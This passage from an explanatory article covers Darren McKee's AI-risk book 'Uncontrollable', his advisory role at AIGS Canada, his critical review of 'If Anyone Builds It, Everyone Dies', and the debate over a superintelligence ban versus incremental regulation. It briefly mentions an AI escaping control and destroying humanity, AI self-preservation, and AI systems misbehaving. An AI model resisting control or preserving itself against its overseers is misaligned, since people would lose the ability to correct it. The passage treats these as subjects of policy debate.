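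McKee's answer was to have AI companies predict what their models will be able to do. A company might say that its next model will use five times as much computing power and list what it will be able to do as a result. If the prediction is mostly right, regulators can trust the company somewhat more, but if it is badly wrong, the company doesn't understand what it is building and should have less freedom to continue. McKee compared this to scientists registering their predictions before a trial.

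The proposal would expose overconfident companies, but a company could predict five models' abilities correctly and still miss a sudden leap in the sixth, which might be the dangerous one. It would work better if companies tested each model *during* training and had to stop when it exceeded their prediction. McKee comes close to this when he asks for predictions at certain levels of training. Even then, companies couldn't check for abilities that nobody had thought to test, such as those in Greenberg's examples.

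McCluskey's complaint is simpler. He says the policies fall short of a moonshot and would make people think "10% more carefully" before carrying on much as before. He is least impressed by labelling, which he says would catch amateur deepfakes but not a misaligned superintelligence or a professional disinformation agency. He thinks stricter liability is one of the safer ideas, but warns that if it slowed American companies much, it could leave the most powerful AI to countries with weaker legal systems. He doesn't mention that no court could award damages after an extinction, so liability can reduce that risk only by deterring companies beforehand.

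The phrase "10% more carefully" understates how much licensing and checks before training could do. A regulator who could refuse permission to train a model would have real power, though how much would depend on the standard the company had to meet. McCluskey's comparison with the Apollo programme is more damaging. He says Apollo relied on rocket scientists who had proved their expertise, while AI safety researchers don't agree on which approaches are promising, and McKee has no plan for deciding whom to trust. Apollo also had an unmistakable test of success, which safe superintelligence lacks. More research funding might produce better ideas, but funders would still struggle to recognise them. McCluskey admits he can't call this a serious flaw in the book, because the leading safety plans are not much better.

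Another admirer objected in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Giving away copies of Uncontrollable by Darren McKee*, that McKee does not go far enough. The writer offers free copies and recommends the book as the best introduction to AI risk for 2023 and 2024, but finds the ending disappointing. McKee's reasons for hope are that the outcome is uncertain and that despair is counterproductive. The second gives people a reason to keep working but no reason to expect success. The writer wants a global moratorium on AGI, but concedes that McKee's proposals on liability and evaluations could amount to one in practice if governments fully implemented them.

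McKee does not entirely disagree. In a LessWrong comment, he said he had thought it strategically better to argue for something desirable, safe AI innovation, than for stopping everything. He added that safety requirements might slow or restrict development if governments made them strong enough.

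## Advocacy since the book and the dispute over how to warn the public

Five weeks before *Uncontrollable* came out, McKee became an adviser to AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada), a non-profit that urges the federal government to prepare for advanced AI. This is his only known formal post in AI advocacy. He has otherwise campaigned through interviews and his own podcast. In September 2025 he argued publicly with people on his own side over a rival book that calls for a worldwide halt to advanced AI.

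### The advisory role at AIGS Canada

AIGS Canada's *News* dates the creation of its Board of Advisors to 12 October 2023. McKee joined Céline Castets-Renard, who works on AI law at the University of Ottawa, Nisarg Shah, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and Mario Gibney, who had co-founded the group. AIGS Canada called the three newcomers "leading experts on artificial intelligence", a generous description of McKee, whom it otherwise described only as a policy adviser and podcast host. The advisers were to comment on policy, give strategic advice and make the group more visible. McKee could help with visibility because he had a podcast and a book about to appear.

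The group had been sending recommendations to the federal government since 2022 and became a non-profit in April 2023. Individual Canadian donors fund it, according to AIGS Canada's *Who we are*, and it runs events, a newsletter and an online forum. Its main product is a yearly white paper. The first came out six days after McKee's appointment, and it is not known what, if anything, he contributed. AIGS also proposed amendments to the AI and Data Act, a 2022 bill that Parliament studied but never passed, and advised on the government's voluntary code of conduct for AI companies. AIGS Canada's *Our Work* claims that the government adopted the top recommendations of the 2023 and 2024 papers, but other groups were lobbying too, so AIGS's influence is hard to judge.

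AIGS Canada (2025) took a more urgent tone in its October 2025 white paper, warning that governments might have less than 18 months before companies built AI smarter than people. The group's founder, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, took the paper to a parliamentary committee on 26 January 2026. According to the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), he asked the government to make AI a cabinet-level priority, hold public hearings across the country, and protect workers and infrastructure. He also wanted Canada to prepare a treaty that the United States and China might sign once a crisis left them no alternative. When one MP asked whether defending against ever more powerful systems was a losing strategy, Tessari L'Allié largely agreed and said that in the long term only an international agreement could keep such systems from being built before people knew how to control them.

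By then McKee had left the board. In 2023 two podcasts introduced him as a current adviser, Data Skeptic in *Uncontrollable AI Risks* and Clearer Thinking on 7 December. His name was missing from the group's list of advisers by 7 November 2025, and in his undated Foresight Institute profile he writes "I was an advisor". He therefore left between those two dates, and neither he nor AIGS seems to have said why.

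He has no later advocacy post, parliamentary testimony or campaign role on the public record. SGEM (2026), a medical podcast on which he appeared in January 2026, introduced him as an author, speaker, policy adviser and podcast host. ControlAI (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, names some of the witnesses from recent hearings on the subject in the Canadian Parliament. Its list includes Max Tegmark, who endorsed McKee's book, but not McKee.

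### Interviews, free copies and sales

McKee promoted the book mainly through long podcast interviews. The Future of Life Institute's *Darren McKee on Uncontrollable Superintelligence* (2023) covered whether AI systems will try to preserve themselves and whether alignment has a single solution. In *Darren McKee on explaining AI risk to the public*, he talked with Hastings-Woodhouse about how a non-expert can navigate online arguments about AI safety. Snell (2024) interviewed him for 87 minutes in *Superintelligence, AI, and Extinction with Darren McKee*, on subjects that included deepfakes. Most of these shows are about AI, philosophy or careful reasoning, so their listeners were probably easier to interest than the newcomers McKee had written for.

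He reached other audiences through two interviews. Balkan Devlen spoke to him for the podcast of the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, an Ottawa think tank that tries to influence federal policy. People who work in politics were more likely to hear this podcast, which suited McKee's view that the most useful thing readers can do is press their political representatives. In January 2026 he gave an interview to *The Skeptics' Guide to Emergency Medicine*. After questions about the book, the host asked which three things an emergency department should find out before adopting an AI tool for triage, note-taking or reading scans. That question has practical importance for doctors now, but it is only distantly related to human extinction.

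On 5 December 2025, McKee's own show, The Reality Check, also released the introduction to *Uncontrollable* as a bonus episode, describing AI safety as "still underrated yet imperative". AI remained one of many subjects on the show, and McKee's next segment was on the history of mistletoe.

The Effective Altruism Forum member who had recommended the book while wishing for a moratorium also gave away copies. At first the member offered to order them from Amazon for anyone who sent an address. From 8 January, apparently in 2024, people could order free copies through Impact Books instead. The donor also offered to pay for local groups to hand out copies, and asked the forum who should get them. It is not known how many copies were given away, or how many went to newcomers. Many people on the forum already worry about AI, so the offer made there will reach others only if forum members pass the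 book on, as the donor hoped they would.

No sales figures are public. The audiobook's description, presumably written by McKee, calls the book a "#1 best seller" on Amazon's Canadian site but gives no date or category. Amazon ranks books in many narrow categories and updates the rankings often, so a book can briefly lead a category with modest sales.

In a forum comment, McKee attributed the book's limited reach to "not having name recognition, existing larger following, and institutional support". This is plausible, since his podcast had a modest audience and he had no publisher's publicity department. He added that people who do read the book "seem to really like it", but this is weaker evidence because readers who give up on a book rarely tell the author.

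### McKee's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The rival book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had the advantages McKee lacked. Yudkowsky had warned about superintelligence for two decades and founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares now leads. A commercial publisher released the book in September 2025, and it became a *New York Times* bestseller. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die, so governments must stop its development everywhere.

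McKee posted his review on 18 September, within days of publication, and called it "An Unfortunate Miss". He thought the book was decent but not excellent, and said the best introduction for a curious layperson was his own book, *Uncontrollable*. He acknowledged a possible conflict of interest and wrote that he had badly wanted to love the new book and see it replace his own. He normally considers self-promotion in a review poor form, but he believed the stakes justified it. Many of the people he wants to reach read only a couple of non-fiction books a year and won't read two about AI.

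If that is right, the two books are competitors, and McKee's conflict of interest is more serious than a little vanity. He judges the rival largely by the standards he set himself as a writer, such as using familiar examples and assuming no scientific knowledge, so his own book unsurprisingly does better. He did ask for someone else to compare the two and offered a free copy to anyone willing.

He praised the use of evolution to show how a goal can go astray. Evolution gave people a desire for sex and sugar, and they invented birth control and artificial sweeteners. He also liked the repeated point that AI systems are grown, not built, and a chapter's account of leaded petrol.

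His main complaint was that the book is too short for such a strong claim. Readers who are told that everyone will die need a great deal of argument, he wrote, and several chapters end just as they are getting going. The authors say it might help if more people understood how frightened the experts are, but then spend very little space explaining this. They leave many common objections to online material, which readers reach through a code at the end of each chapter. McKee expected most people to ignore the codes, especially those listening to the audiobook.

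McKee compared the books' lengths using their audiobooks, which run to over six hours for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and over ten for *Uncontrollable*. He estimated that his own book was 40 to 60 per cent longer, although ten hours is 67 per cent longer than six. Running time is a rough guide to length because narrators read at different speeds, and length is a rough guide to the quality of a book's argument. McKee wanted *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to be at least 20 per cent longer, which he thought would still keep it under 300 pages.

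He also thought the style would lose the readers the book most needed. Many chapters open with parables, some about aliens, whose characters talk in a forced way to make a point. He preferred to start with experiences almost everyone has had, and his own chapter on risk begins with food poisoning. He had the same concern about the scientific passages, writing that most people don't really know how evolution works, so an author who relies on it has to explain it first. He thought the passage on sexual selection went by too fast for anyone new to the idea.

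The middle of the book tells a story in which an AI escapes control and destroys humanity. McKee knew that such stories are hard to write. People want to know how it could happen, but when given a scenario they pick at a detail and dismiss the rest. Each added detail makes a story feel more believable while making it less likely to come true exactly as told. As a former foresight analyst, he wanted the book to start from real events, extend them into the near future and show a range of outcomes. He feared that a single dramatic story would confirm many people's suspicion that AI risk is science fiction. He had hoped to send his own readers to the story, because *Uncontrollable* has no scenario.

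McKee was harshest about Yudkowsky and Soares's proposals. They would make it illegal to own more than eight GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI, outside an international monitoring system. They would also ban the publication of AI research and have governments bomb data centres as a last resort. McKee admitted that the limit of eight first seemed laughable to him, when companies were training models on tens of thousands of chips and planning data centres with 100,000. He was ready to be persuaded, but he found no account of how governments, companies or billionaires would react, or of what would happen if the policy wrecked the economy and voters removed the politicians behind it.

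Nobody knows how few chips a dangerous system would need, and better methods keep reducing the number, so a cautious regulator would set the limit well below the size of today's projects. But that doesn't answer McKee's question about how anyone could get the rule adopted and enforced. He was right that a book demanding such a rule should try to answer it.

### The case for the rival book

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with some of this but reached a different verdict. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he called the book's first two parts "the best available explanation of the basic case for AI misalignment risk" for general readers. He knew of nothing else for laypeople that was "half as good", and thought it a shocking oversight that nobody had written such a book earlier. McKee noticed this remark, having already written such a book, *Uncontrollable*.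 Shlegeris doesn't mention *Uncontrollable*, so we can't infer much from his praise about how the two books compare. He also admits he is not very good at predicting what laypeople will like.

Shlegeris disliked the third part, on what to do, enough to suggest skipping it. McKee wanted its proposals explained in more detail, but Shlegeris thought they were the wrong proposals and that more detail wouldn't help.

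On LessWrong, a user called yams, who had been involved with the book at MIRI, defended its length. Yams argued that even well-educated readers may not pick up a book past a certain length, and that the team had weighed McKee's points against others during months of drafting, with comments from about 100 outsiders. Yams conceded a good deal, including disliking the scenario and wanting more detailed plans in the last part, but regarded these as close calls that McKee was treating as obvious blunders. In yams's view, the review mostly showed that "Darren's guess is different from Nate's". Yams, who had not read McKee's own book, added that it did not appear to have worked, perhaps for reasons unrelated to its quality.

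Another commenter guessed that a book 20 per cent longer would lose 20 per cent of its readers and convince an extra 5 per cent of those who remained, and concluded that the shorter book was better. But that depends on how persuasive the shorter book is. If it convinces 30 per cent of 1,000 readers, it wins over 300 people, while the longer one convinces 35 per cent of 800, or 280. If it convinces only 10 per cent, it wins over 100 people and the longer one 120. McKee didn't believe that a little extra length would put off anything like a fifth of readers, but neither he nor the commenter had data.

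Yams's general point is sound, and McKee accepted it, agreeing that there were "guesses all over the place". His review had already said that only time would tell how the public would respond. Yams also worried that lukewarm reviews from sympathisers could cause the poor reception they predicted, by discouraging people from recommending the book to their families. Another commenter thought the movement should unite behind the book because it was already famous, even if a slightly better introduction existed. McKee replied that recommending both would take little effort. He feared that the campaign would succeed in selling "the wrong book" and leave readers less engaged than they might have been.

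### A halt or safe innovation

The quarrel over style reflects a disagreement about what to ask for. McKee described his rivals' strategy as arguing for "Not X", an end to AI progress, and his own as arguing "For Y", safe AI innovation. He would propose five to ten measures that more people could accept, find allies wherever he could and make progress in small steps. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a single demand. They fear that causes such as deepfakes would distract from the danger of extinction and put off people who dislike regulation.

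McKee's argument is about which measures can pass, and he concedes that both approaches are unlikely to succeed. But a measure's value also depends on how much danger it would remove. Suppose a halt has a 5 per cent chance of adoption and would remove 80 per cent of the danger, while a package of modest rules has a 50 per cent chance and would remove 10 per cent. On average the halt removes 4 per cent of the danger and the package 5 per cent, so McKee is narrowly right. If the halt's chance were 10 per cent, it would remove 8 per cent on average, and he would be clearly wrong. And if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, rules that only make companies more careful would remove almost none of the danger, however easily they pass.

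So the choice depends heavily on whether partial measures work, which McKee's review hardly discusses. Shlegeris accepts that a superintelligence built with today's methods in today's world might well be fatal, but he argues that the world may have changed by the time anyone can build one. Researchers will have seen more AI systems misbehave, and they may have capable but weaker systems to help them. He thinks the years before then offer many chances to reduce the risk, so he favours "relatively incremental interventions". A commenter on his review found this far too hopeful, writing that alignment research was still at the stage of alchemy and that Shlegeris was in effect expecting AI to help it progress to a successful first moon landing in about three years.

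The two strategies overlap more than McKee's contrast suggests. He wants governments to track powerful chips, which they would also have to do to enforce a halt, so a country that adopted his programme would already have part of the system a halt requires. A campaign for a halt would do less to advance his programme, because it may leave no such system in place if it wins neither a halt nor any lesser measure.

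McKee thought the demand for a halt looked "completely and utterly unrealistic", but events in Canada in 2026 suggest that he underestimated how many politicians would publicly support a ban if someone explained the danger to them directly. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks Canada to negotiate an international agreement, with verification, that would prohibit superintelligence. More than 30 MPs and senators backed it at its launch, according to the AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. They included Liberals, Conservatives and the Bloc Québécois, whose 22 MPs signed as a group and make up roughly two thirds of the total. ControlAI says it had briefed more than 120 parliamentarians in about nine months. But the supporters are a small minority of a Parliament with over 400 members, and signing a statement is far easier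 than negotiating a treaty. They also endorsed only a ban on superintelligence, not a limit of eight chips or an end to published research, the proposals McKee found hardest to take seriously. The government has so far moved in smaller steps. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, released days after the campaign began, promotes the wide use of AI on "a foundation of trust and safety". A bill introduced that June would make chatbot companies act responsibly. Tessari L'Allié welcomed it as a first step whose value would depend on the details, according to Ridder (2026), in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*. In Britain, where more than 70 lawmakers asked the prime minister to support a ban, the government replied that it was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence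 ban, No 10 says no*.
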